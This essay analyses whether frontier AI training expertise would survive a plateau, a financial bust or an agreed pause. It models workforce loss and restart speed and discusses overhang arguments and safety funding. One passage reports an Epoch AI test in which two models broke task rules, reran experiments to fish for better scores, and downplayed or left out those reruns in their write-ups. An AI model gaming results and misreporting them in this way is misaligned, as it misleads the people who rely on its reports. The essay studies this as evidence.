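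Fewer people take part in frontier training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens of others from the same teams. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, reinforcement learning is a later stage that rewards good results, and inference is running the finished model. Since the company still planned to start pretraining its next model in January, the teams were probably several times larger than the group that left them. If ten companies worldwide had 300 such people each, the total would be 3,000. The ten and the 300 are both guesses, but a total in the thousands is more plausible than one in the hundreds.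 By comparison, perhaps a few dozen people could train a deep network to recognise images in 2000.

Most of these thousands of people know only part of the process. Someone who keeps a cluster of chips working together may know little about choosing training data. A company therefore needs a large share of its team to stay, whereas in 2000 one person like LeCun could have most of a laboratory's knowledge of convolutional networks.

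Their employers have changed too. Hinton and Bengio had university posts in 2000, but commercial interest and the cost of equipment have since drawn researchers from universities into industry, as Senator notes. Unlike a professor with a permanent post, a pretraining specialist has a job only while a company thinks another large model is worth the money.

The main American companies are also close together. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are headquartered less than an hour's drive away. Staff who leave one company can easily join another, but a fall in the market would probably hit most of these employers at once. China is the other large centre, and many of its developers publish their models' weights. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption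 in chip supply. Chinese teams might therefore run short of equipment sooner, though they would be less affected if American investors lost confidence.

### What is public and what is secret

The free libraries that companies released from 2015 onwards still make it easy to train an ordinary network, and researchers continue to publish new training methods. But the leading companies reveal little about how they train their largest models, and they are guarding the trained models more closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said one reason for delaying its next model was to better protect the company's model weights. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

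This security makes theft less likely, but it also means fewer copies outside the company. If the company failed and its administrators didn't know which files mattered, outsiders could do little to preserve them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial backup. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. By that measure, losing every closed model would set users back by roughly half a year. The gap could be wider in other subjects, and a team that downloads a model doesn't learn how to train its successor.

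| Carrier | Around 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Perhaps dozens able to train deep image networks | Probably thousands involved in frontier training |
| Teams | A few small groups, one recently broken up | Large teams at a few companies |
| Documents | Scattered tricks and one practical handbook | Many published methods, few details of the largest runs |
| Code | Specialist simulators with few users | Free libraries that companies maintain |
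| Products | Check readers and fraud detection | Assistants and coding tools with large revenues |
| Trained models | Could do one narrow task | Can write code and carry out some research |

### AI models as carriers

Unlike the networks in the Bell Labs check readers, today's models can explain how to train another network, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called it the automated research intern he had been waiting for, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

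If models could do all of this work, a company that lost its training team could have its best model train the next one. Epoch AI tested a small part of that job by giving two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of graphics chip time each to invent a better way of improving a language model after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published such a method, called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen it.

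Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. That fell to 15 per cent when Owen and Bye accounted for how much the method slowed training and excluded gains made by breaking the rules of the task. Fable 5's method made no improvement.

Newer models had probably been trained on text about SDPO, but they also scored lower than the original. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several bad results. O'Neill had a similar problem when he built LeCun's network from published papers in 2006, because he knew the design but still had to make it perform well.

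Fable 5 and Sol also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. An experienced researcher can catch this by reading the records, but a company that had lost its experienced researchers might believe the results.

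Epoch AI has also tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. But none of the six models in the November test met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

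These tests don't involve running a large cluster, and laboratories may have better models than the public ones. If the tasks were comparable, the rise in Fable's score within a month is another reason not to treat these limits as permanent. A plateau would keep them in place for a while, however. If progress stopped at about the level of late 2026, models would preserve a great deal of programming skill and most of what is in print, but people would still have to judge which experiments were worth running and whether the results were real. If progress stopped two years later, people might have much less to contribute.

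### What people still learn for themselves

The tools that preserve knowledge may also reduce the number of people who understand it. STOC's organisers worry that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, its field or why anyone wanted to solve it. They expect people who work this way to struggle to explain what to work on next. Feige (2026) also observes that conference-quality papers done almost entirely by AI are becoming more common, in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*.

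STOC responded by limiting each author to five papers and requiring a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each one. Authors may use AI to prepare the video, but at least one author must appear in it and give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Even with these rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

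STOC's rules are a precaution, and the organisers give no figures for how many authors don't understand their papers. Theory also differs from training a model, where the result can be useful even if nobody can explain it. But an engineer who leaves every failed run to an AI system gets little practice at diagnosing failures, which was the hardest skill to learn from books. A headcount would not show this loss, which could happen during a boom.

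Computer science enrolment at American colleges has also fallen, perhaps partly because students expect fewer entry-level programming jobs. If so, they are making the same kind of career judgement that Bengio's reluctant students made in the early 2000s.

A fall in computer science enrollment might have little effect on the leading companies for some years, because most of those students would never have trained a frontier model and the field also recruits from physics and mathematics. It would matter more after a long interruption, when the companies would need to replace people who had left.

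### The expert systems precedent

Senator compares the present boom with the one in expert systems. Estimates typically put investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985, while corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure is more than 80 times as large after inflation, although the two estimates may not cover the same things. Research interest has grown even more abruptly. The number of AAAI conference papers with large language models in their titles rose from two in 2023 to 264 in 2025.

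None of the four best-known companies that specialised in expert systems exists today, but they took a long time to disappear. The British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and Inference Corporation was sold in 1999. Teknowledge closed some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. Database companies such as Oracle added rule-based processing to their own products. The technique outlived the companies, and many of the careers probably did too, but people who knew it increasingly worked on something else.

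Symbolics and its rivals sold workstations built for the programming language LISP, mainly to research laboratories, until cheaper general-purpose machines replaced them. Today's AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies and fit into ordinary computing systems, so a bust would be less likely to leave researchers without anyone to make or maintain their equipment.

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology disappoints and loses its funding, as happened with expert systems. In realism, enthusiasm fades gradually and the technology becomes one useful component among many. In an "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds its promise, as the internet eventually did. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but doesn't rule out an explosion.

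In 2025 he cited a finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI trials were failing. Models have improved so much since then that general disillusionment with their abilities is harder to imagine, but profits could still disappoint investors. Realism would also be harder on experts than it sounds, because once a model is an ordinary component, most customers need someone to install it and very few need someone to train a new one.

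### A plateau with revenue intact

If models stopped improving but customers kept paying, companies would have little reason to lay people off quickly. The first to leave would probably be researchers who had joined to build more capable systems and could be choosy about where they worked. Some would found start-ups to try different approaches, and others would go to universities or apply existing models to subjects such as biology. Most of the rest would stay for the high pay and access to chips.

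The greater risk is that people would stay but change jobs within the company. A pretraining team with no promising way to make a better model could work on making the current one cheaper to run. Something similar happened at SRI in the 1960s, where Rosen's group stayed together and prospered after it gave up neural networks. Frontier training would probably not stop completely, since rivals would keep looking for a way out of the plateau and old models would need newer information. But companies might do large training runs less often, and fewer new employees would take part in one.

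Revenue might also fall before long. If open-weight developers are about seven months behind and the leading companies stop improving their models, free models could catch up within a year or so. The leaders would then have to compete on price, and Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is already falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Profits wouldn't necessarily disappear, because business customers also pay for reliability, security and support, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. But a long technical plateau could well cause a financial bust for companies that sell little besides AI.

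### A financial bust

The leading companies have had little time to build up reserves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) described Anthropic as having just scraped together two profitable quarters in a row. The company went public on 19 November, according to the date on a photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Its shares fell below their initial price of $83 the following week, then rose to almost $99 by 30 November. Such swings are common after a listing, but they directly affect employees paid partly in shares.

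Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 in salary and $700,000 a year in shares. If the shares lose 80 per cent of their value, her pay falls from $1 million to $440,000. That is less than half her former income, but about as much as typical AI specialists earned at the height of the 2017 hiring boom. Few jobs outside AI would pay more, and other AI companies' shares would probably have fallen too. The drop in pay alone might therefore not drive many people out of the field, but layoffs would, and so would a belief that the shares will never recover.

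Start-ups that depend on their next round of investment would probably lose staff first. At larger companies, recent hires would be at risk, as junior people were in other fields, and managers might expect AI systems to do the new hires' work. Google and Meta have other sources of profit, so they could hire some experienced people. Others would go to finance or ordinary software companies, where they would keep programming but stop training large models.

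A pretraining specialist who lost access to a cluster could not practise alone. LeCun kept up much of his skill at AT&T with software that ran on an ordinary computer, and Simard's best network needed only a small public dataset. Researchers could still run small experiments today, but wouldn't learn from these how to notice when hundreds of chips have silently gone out of sync, as happened during BLOOM's training.

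The clusters would still exist after their owners failed. Creditors would want to sell or rent them, perhaps cheaply enough for universities to afford more computing power than they have now. New training teams could then form as old ones broke up, depending on how soon the chips changed hands and whether someone could pay for the electricity.

A failed company's trained models would also go to a buyer. When NCR got the patents on convolutional networks in 1996, it had nobody who understood them. A buyer today could use the model to help make sense of the code that came with it. But the buyer would have a hard time improving the model unless it also got the records of failed experiments and some of the people who had run them.

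### An agreed pause or a slower pace

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support work with other countries on methods for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. It seeks the option to gain time for security measures and stronger oversight, and does not ask for an immediate pause. It doesn't cover what employees would do during that time, but designing and checking such limits would take people who understand frontier training.

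In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI research done by AI. A company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build more capable ones. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

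A 60-day waiting period would hardly disperse anyone, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, expect it to slow progress little for the same reason. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop completely. A complete stop would be much harder on the training teams.

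Anthropic's delay to its next model is the best recent example of how a slowdown affects staff. The company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and reassigned staff to alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards. The dozens who moved earlier have been reassigned indefinitely. Smaller capabilities experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. Nobody seems to have lost a job because of the delay.

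Such transfers should preserve a lot of skill, because people who build safeguards for a model still work with the same code and the same colleagues. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic chose the delay while its business was doing well. During a pause of several years, a pretraining specialist on a monitoring team would gradually become a monitoring specialist.

An older proposal was more explicit about how researchers should spend a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and research to focus on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. They also called for public funding of technical safety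 research. A plan like this would keep many researchers employed in AI, but few would practise training larger models.

Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. This would create another role for experienced people, and it would suit someone who can tell a healthy training run from a faulty one. Evaluators would see current practice, so their knowledge might stay more up to date than that of someone who had left for a university. But there would be far fewer of these posts than jobs on training teams.

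People who disagreed with a strict pause would probably leave first, along with specialists whose work it banned. They might go to companies that make smaller, permitted models, or to countries outside the agreement. A company that slowed down alone could also lose staff to faster rivals. Amodei claims that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and tells new employees to say so to the companies they turned down. He has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible for people who chose Anthropic for that reason. An agreement covering all the main companies would reduce the problem, because moving to a rival would no longer let staff return to frontier training.

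A pause could also remove AI models as carriers of expertise, at least for a time, if it banned their use in capabilities research. Some supporters of a long pause might welcome this, along with the dispersal of training teams, because they think more powerful AI should not exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly saw the loss of tacit knowledge as a possible route to nuclear disarmament. Anyone who wants a short pause and a careful return to development would want to preserve the expertise, and would need to pay for people to stay in practice.

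### Would the expertise stay or scatter?

The simplest reason to expect the expertise to survive is that many people have it. If 3,000 people take part in frontier training and nine in ten leave, 300 remain, which is far more than kept deep networks going in 2000. But 300 people spread over 100 employers aren't a training team. A few people could keep convolutional networks alive because each could build a whole network. The general skill of training neural networks is therefore very likely to survive, but frontier training expertise will survive only if enough people with complementary skills stay together or can find each other again.

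Expertise recorded in papers, code and models is a further reason for confidence, since a newcomer can now start with free libraries, an open-weight model and an AI assistant trained on the literature. Epoch AI's SDPO experiment weakens this argument, because even models with knowledge of the published method couldn't match its results. The details of the largest training runs aren't public either. Still, a laboratory that keeps its own records and gives its models access to them would be much better placed than the experiment suggests, because the experiment tested inventing or rebuilding a method rather than resuming a well-documented project.

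AI also has profitable uses, which give companies a reason to keep paying experts. The Bell Labs check reader had paying customers too, and its team broke up anyway. But reading checks was a tiny part of AT&T's business, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell hardly anything except AI. Their managers would try much harder to keep their teams, though they would have less income from other businesses to pay them with.

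The main reason to expect dispersal is that people can't practise frontier training without a cluster, and most owners could not afford to run one at a loss. But a company can learn a lot from smaller runs, as Anthropic is trying to do during its delay, and someone would probably buy the chips. I expect a gap between owners would do less harm than every owner using the chips only to serve customers, because that could last for years without anybody noticing that expertise was being lost.

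Skill that belongs to a particular team is harder to preserve, but experienced people can build new teams. John Schulman, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had earlier worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Moves like his show that people take much of this skill with them when investors are funding new laboratories, but during a bust or a strict pause there might be no new laboratory to join.

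Because their pay is tied to share prices, a stock market bust would quickly cut the pay of training teams. This is probably the weakest part of the argument that the teams would disperse, since an engineer whose shares lost 80 per cent of their value would still earn more than in most other jobs. She would be more likely to leave because her company had cancelled its next large training run.

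## How surviving or lost expertise would change the speed of a restart

Developers could make several years' progress very quickly after a pause in AI only if they still had people who knew how to use the improved chips. Opponents of a pause often argue that it would only postpone progress, because chips would keep improving while nobody trained a larger model. They usually take for granted that skilled people would still be available.

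### The overhang argument

The argument needs four things to be true.

1. Chips, data and untried ideas build up during the stall.
2. The people who can turn these inputs into a better model are still available.
3. The stall ends suddenly, so developers can use everything at once.
4. Developers can make good use of far more computing power without having practised on the sizes in between.

AI would then improve faster than before, perhaps until it reached the level it would have had without the stall.

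*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to very fast progress, which would leave people less time to see what a system was doing and correct it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, wants society to be able to slow AI down, but lists overhangs among the possible harms of doing so, because society would not have adapted to the accumulated progress.

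A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power, which means a fourfold improvement every year. The commenter cited a graphics chip that was four times as good as its predecessor, but the two chips came out about two years apart. At that rate, the gain over three years would still be eightfold.

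*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* includes three kinds of overhang (investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency) but none for skilled people.

### Overhangs in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and concluded in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that there are none.

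The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but these became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. Once a jet car took the record in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years, though they didn't quite return to the old trend and soon levelled off. Optical cables did catch up fully after a pause, but they paused because the next generation of cable needed three design changes at once, so they are a precedent for a technical plateau rather than a ban. The discussion on the LessWrong version of the post, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, added one more possible case, the US Navy between the world wars, but no other great power's navy showed the same pattern.

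AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban also discourages investors. Their money might return quickly, but people who have changed careers take longer to win back. And if AI companies stopped buying chips for larger models, chips would probably improve more slowly.

The several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because a technology can show this kind of overhang only if something outside it stopped its progress, and probably few of the graphs include such a stop. Neural networks may be a better precedent than any of them, given how fast they progressed after their second low period. AI Impacts might not count this case, because the decline had technical causes as well as social ones. The case supports the claim that inputs build up, but it also shows that a shortage of experts can limit progress,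 since companies competed for about 50 of them when the field recovered.

### Whether the people would still be there

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple ways a laboratory might progress after a pause. It could catch up with where it would have been, or it could resume at its old rate, so that a two-year pause leaves it two years behind. The outcome would probably be somewhere in between, partly because laboratories learn by doing. A training run of 10²⁸ operations should go better for a laboratory that did one of 10²⁷ operations the year before. Progress also helps a laboratory hire and keep researchers, so a stall could drive away the people it would need to catch up.

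A lack of skilled people can delay a restart even when the designs exist. Military Times' *Space industry lacks workers needed to rebuild satellites lost in war* (2026) describes a study by the research organisation RAND on how fast the United States could replace military satellites. The target was to replace them within 12 to 24 months, but RAND found that shortages of engineers, technicians and assemblers could take years to close. Satellites need far more manual work than AI models, so AI companies would probably recover faster.

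Some AI research also needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips for about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. Experts could therefore continue small-scale research during a bust, or illegally during a ban. But many methods that work in small experiments do badly in large ones, which need a cluster.

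### A simple model of the workforce

Suppose a share *d* of the experts leaves each year for *T* years, and the workforce then grows by a share *g* each year. The share left at the end of the stall is (1 − *d*)^*T*, and the time needed to return to the old number is

recovery time = *T* × ln(1/(1 − *d*)) / ln(1 + *g*)

The rates below are illustrative.

| Stall | Experts left | Recovery at 25% growth a year | At 50% | At 100% |
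|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 10% leaving a year | 97% | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 5 years, 10% leaving a year | 59% | 2.4 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 2 years, 30% leaving a year | 49% | 3.2 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 years, 30% leaving a year | 17% | 8.0 years | 4.4 years | 2.6 years |

If the number of researchers grew by 50 per cent a year after a stall, it would double about every 20 months, which is within the range estimated for neural network researchers after 2012. At that rate, recovery would take about a quarter as long as the stall if 10 per cent of researchers had left each year, and nearly as long as the stall if 30 per cent had. Recovering from two years of 30 per cent losses would therefore take longer than recovering from five years of 10 per cent losses.

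A short wait would slow a restart very little. If staff left at 10 per cent a year during one of the 60-day waits that Gould and Bostock modelled, recovery would take about two weeks. Few people would leave because of a wait that short.

The field could grow at a quite different rate after a stall than it did after 2012. People who had watched colleagues lose their jobs might hesitate to join, as students did after earlier busts. But many of the people who left would still know most of what they needed, and could return faster than newcomers could learn. The formula also covers only the return to the old number of experts. The field would probably have grown without the stall, and reaching that larger number would take longer.

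### Fewer people with more chips

A smaller workforce could still make fast progress if it had much more computing power. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose computing power quadruples every year. In the model, research speed at a given level of AI capability rises with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling computing power doubles the speed.

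Gan's model has no workforce, but adding one gives a rough idea of its importance. If research speed is also proportional to the number of experts, and computing power grows by a factor *c* each year, then after *T* years research restarts at

[(1 − *d*) × √*c*]^*T*

times its old speed. With Gan's fourfold growth and five years of 10 per cent exits, it restarts 19 times as fast. Even with 30 per cent exits it restarts about five times as fast, though only a sixth of the experts are left.

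Computing power probably wouldn't grow fourfold during a stall, because AI companies would have less reason to buy chips. For research to restart at its old speed, *c* has to be at least 1/(1 − *d*)². Computing power would therefore have to grow by 23 per cent a year to make up for 10 per cent of researchers leaving, and double every year to make up for 30 per cent.

This calculation assumes that extra chips can make up for missing people. If each expert can use only a limited number of chips, the extra ones go unused, and a laboratory with a sixth of its experts works at a sixth of its old speed. With 30 per cent exits, the modelled speed therefore ranges from a sixth of the old speed to five times the old speed, depending on how well chips can replace experts.

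AI systems make the faster outcome more likely, because they can use chips to do research without a matching number of people. If they made each remaining expert twice as productive as before the stall, recovery at 50 per cent growth would take 1.7 years less. In the worst row of the table, it would take 2.7 years instead of 4.4. But people still have to judge the models' experiments, and a strict pause might ban using AI systems this way.

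### Faded skills and broken teams

The workforce model also assumes that the experts who stay keep all their skill. If 10 per cent of experts leave each year and those who stay lose 10 per cent of their skill each year, 35 per cent of the original expertise is left after five years, and recovery takes 2.6 years instead of 1.3. If skill is lost at 39 per cent a year, the rate Benkard estimated for aircraft production, recovery would take more than seven years. Both recovery times are probably too long, since people with rusty skills should relearn them faster than newcomers can learn them.

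Experts are also worth more to people they have worked with for a long time. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied American inventors whose co-inventors died early. Eight years later, the surviving inventors earned 4 per cent less and had 15 per cent fewer citation-weighted patents, with the losses coming from close-knit teams. Baghai, Silva and Ye found a similar effect in *Teams and Bankruptcy*. Inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, but those who moved to a new company together became more productive. A buyer of a failed AI company might therefore do better to hire a whole training team than the same number of people from different places.

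A headcount can mislead, because a company can keep some of its experts and still lose a speciality it needs. Suppose a training run needs at least one experienced person in each of ten specialities, and a company has five people in each. If people leave independently at 10 per cent a year, the company has an 89 per cent chance of still covering all ten specialities after five years. At 30 per cent a year the chance is 0.6 per cent, even though eight or nine of its 50 people remain on average. In practice, a sensible company would pay its last expert in a speciality to stay, or hire a replacement. Even at the 30 per cent rate, 60 such companies would still have about 50 experts in each speciality between them, so the problem would be bringing them together.

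Losing established people can also help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after the early death of a star life scientist, the star's collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published much more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. If AI reached a plateau because of the limits of current methods, the dispersal of experts might make room for better ones. It would help less with a restart after a pause, because developers would mostly want to continue with methods that already worked.

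### The minimum group

In the workforce model, even one remaining expert can rebuild the field, but in practice newcomers need somewhere to learn. If experienced people each train one newcomer every two years, the workforce can grow by 50 per cent a year. They can't do this if they are scattered among companies that no longer train large models. If too few experts remain, newcomers have no working team to join, and the growth rate may fall close to zero until someone builds one.

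The US Navy asked RAND a similar question when, for the first time, it had no new nuclear submarine to design. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) compared keeping extra designers at two shipyards with letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later. It estimated that the next design would cost least if Electric Boat kept at least about 800 designers and engineers through the gap and Newport News about 1,050, including those who still had other work.

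For Electric Boat, RAND estimated that letting staff go would add about three years to a 15-year design. Keeping the 800 staff would prevent this delay and cost about 10 per cent less overall. At Newport News, the estimated saving was 36 per cent. These estimates come from a simulation using data from the shipyards, which stood to gain if their staff were kept. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) had already advised Britain to keep a core of designers when demand was low.

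RAND's numbers are estimates of the size of the workforce that is cheapest to keep, and a smaller group might still be able to rebuild the skill at greater cost. Nobody seems to have estimated either size for frontier training. A useful minimum would probably be one complete team that trains a fairly large model every year or two and takes on new people each time. Two teams at different companies would be safer, in case one company failed.

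The designers also needed real work to stay in practice. They could improve existing submarines or design new ones that the Navy might never build, but RAND doubted that this would be enough. It preferred starting the next design in 2009 instead of 2014 and spreading the work over 20 years, which would need no extra staff.

Some proposals would slow AI in a similar way. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, but sees choosing its speed as different. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's chips used for capabilities research and moving the rest to customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven surge in AI research by about a year. Because teams would continue some capabilities research,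 they should keep much more of their skill than in a full pause.

### Whether a faster restart is more dangerous

A faster restart leaves less time to test each new model before the next one arrives. AI Impacts thinks losing that time would be worst when AI is close to very dangerous capabilities, because safety researchers would then have the most powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with.

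In Gan's model, a faster restart could also reduce risk. The model counts two sources of danger: having a powerful AI in use, which adds risk every month, and each advance to a stronger one. The scenario covers 18 months of full-speed progress, from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts, and assumes a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI along the way. A one-year pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the laboratory resumes with more chips and spends less time with the later, more dangerous systems. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory spends the year with a more dangerous system.

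The 75 per cent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the result depends on how danger is assumed to change with speed. In the model, moving twice as fast doubles the monthly danger from advances but halves the number of months, so the total danger stays the same. If monthly danger rises more steeply than speed, a quick catch-up can make the pause harmful. A steeper rise seems plausible to me, since people need time to notice a problem, but nobody has measured it.

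Intact expertise would also include safety researchers and people who remember which warnings mattered and which tests missed faults. If those people left while the chips and code remained, the next developers could repeat old mistakes with more powerful systems. The most dangerous case is probably a company that loses its safety staff but keeps its training team.

### Where dispersed experts would go

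When experts disperse, a restart slows only in the places they leave. If strict rules covered only some countries, AI experts might move to countries with weaker oversight, just as some medical researchers left the United States after funding gaps. A financial bust could also push experts towards whoever still had money, including governments that wanted AI for their armed forces.

Secret projects would also want to hire AI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last decades and would restrict research as well as chips. It estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level.

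If the workforce shrank by that much, rebuilding it would take roughly six to 11 years at a growth rate of 50 per cent a year. But experts who obeyed a ban would keep their expertise for at least some years, so recovery after a short ban would be much quicker. Employing them openly in permitted work would also make secret recruitment harder, because inspectors would know where they were and they would have more to lose.

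Hardware is easier to remove than expertise. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause together, and each could destroy the other's new chips if the deal broke down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says this could be done with remote kill switches, or by putting the chips in data centres in third countries, which a rival could destroy without starting a world war. Either method would remove much of the stock of chips but leave the experts and their ideas.

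An agreed pause may also need both sides to keep the ability to restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a leading country and one six months behind it both stop. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after two years, it would need less than six, because its computing power would have kept growing. In this example, the agreement holds only while the leader would have at least 6.9 months to respond by restarting its own work, which is the case until about month 19.

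Gan assumes that the leader can restart at once. If the leader first needed two months to reassemble its training teams, the limit would move to about month 11 under the same equations. The follower might have lost experts too, which would slow its secret work and move the limit later. The agreement therefore becomes more fragile if the country keeping its promise loses more expertise than the one cheating. If both lose a similar amount, the limit could stay roughly where it was.

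### Keeping safety teams funded

Safety teams would most need protection in a financial bust, when companies would look for savings and much safety work earns nothing directly. Paying 500 researchers $500,000 each would cost $250 million a year, about a thousandth of what companies invested in AI in 2024. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the chips that safety researchers also need. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving chips away from capabilities research raises the share for safety and other non-capabilities research from 4 to 11 per cent.

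In Gan's model, safety research done during a pause lowers the risk much more than the pause itself. Under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research reduces danger, a one-year pause in which safety researchers got the chips freed from capabilities research lowered the chance of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points. An early pause in which nobody learned anything lowered it by 4.7 points. The size of the benefit depends on how useful safety research is, which is largely unknown. Gan also assumes that there are people to do the research, so chips alone would not produce the benefit.

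Funding safety teams could also help a pause last. When both countries do matching safety research and can check each other's work, Gan's agreement holds until about month 25 instead of month 19, because cooperating becomes more valuable and cheating becomes less tempting.

Ending a pause safely may also depend on these teams. The proposed agreement on superintelligence suggests lifting its restrictions only when, among other conditions, alignment research has a record of solving problems over several years. A government that let the field disperse would have nobody to build that record, and would have to either extend the pause or resume development without the record. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a complete pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the race might then resume in worse conditions. If that is right, safety researchers should keep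 working throughout the pause, because there may not be time to rehire them.

Safety researchers could also speed up a restart. Many of them can run experiments on large models, and some could move to capabilities teams within weeks. A funder who wants to avoid this could ask for published safety methods and regular training of new safety staff, and could restrict transfers for the first months after a pause. People could still resign to join a training team, but these conditions would keep a working safety team in place.
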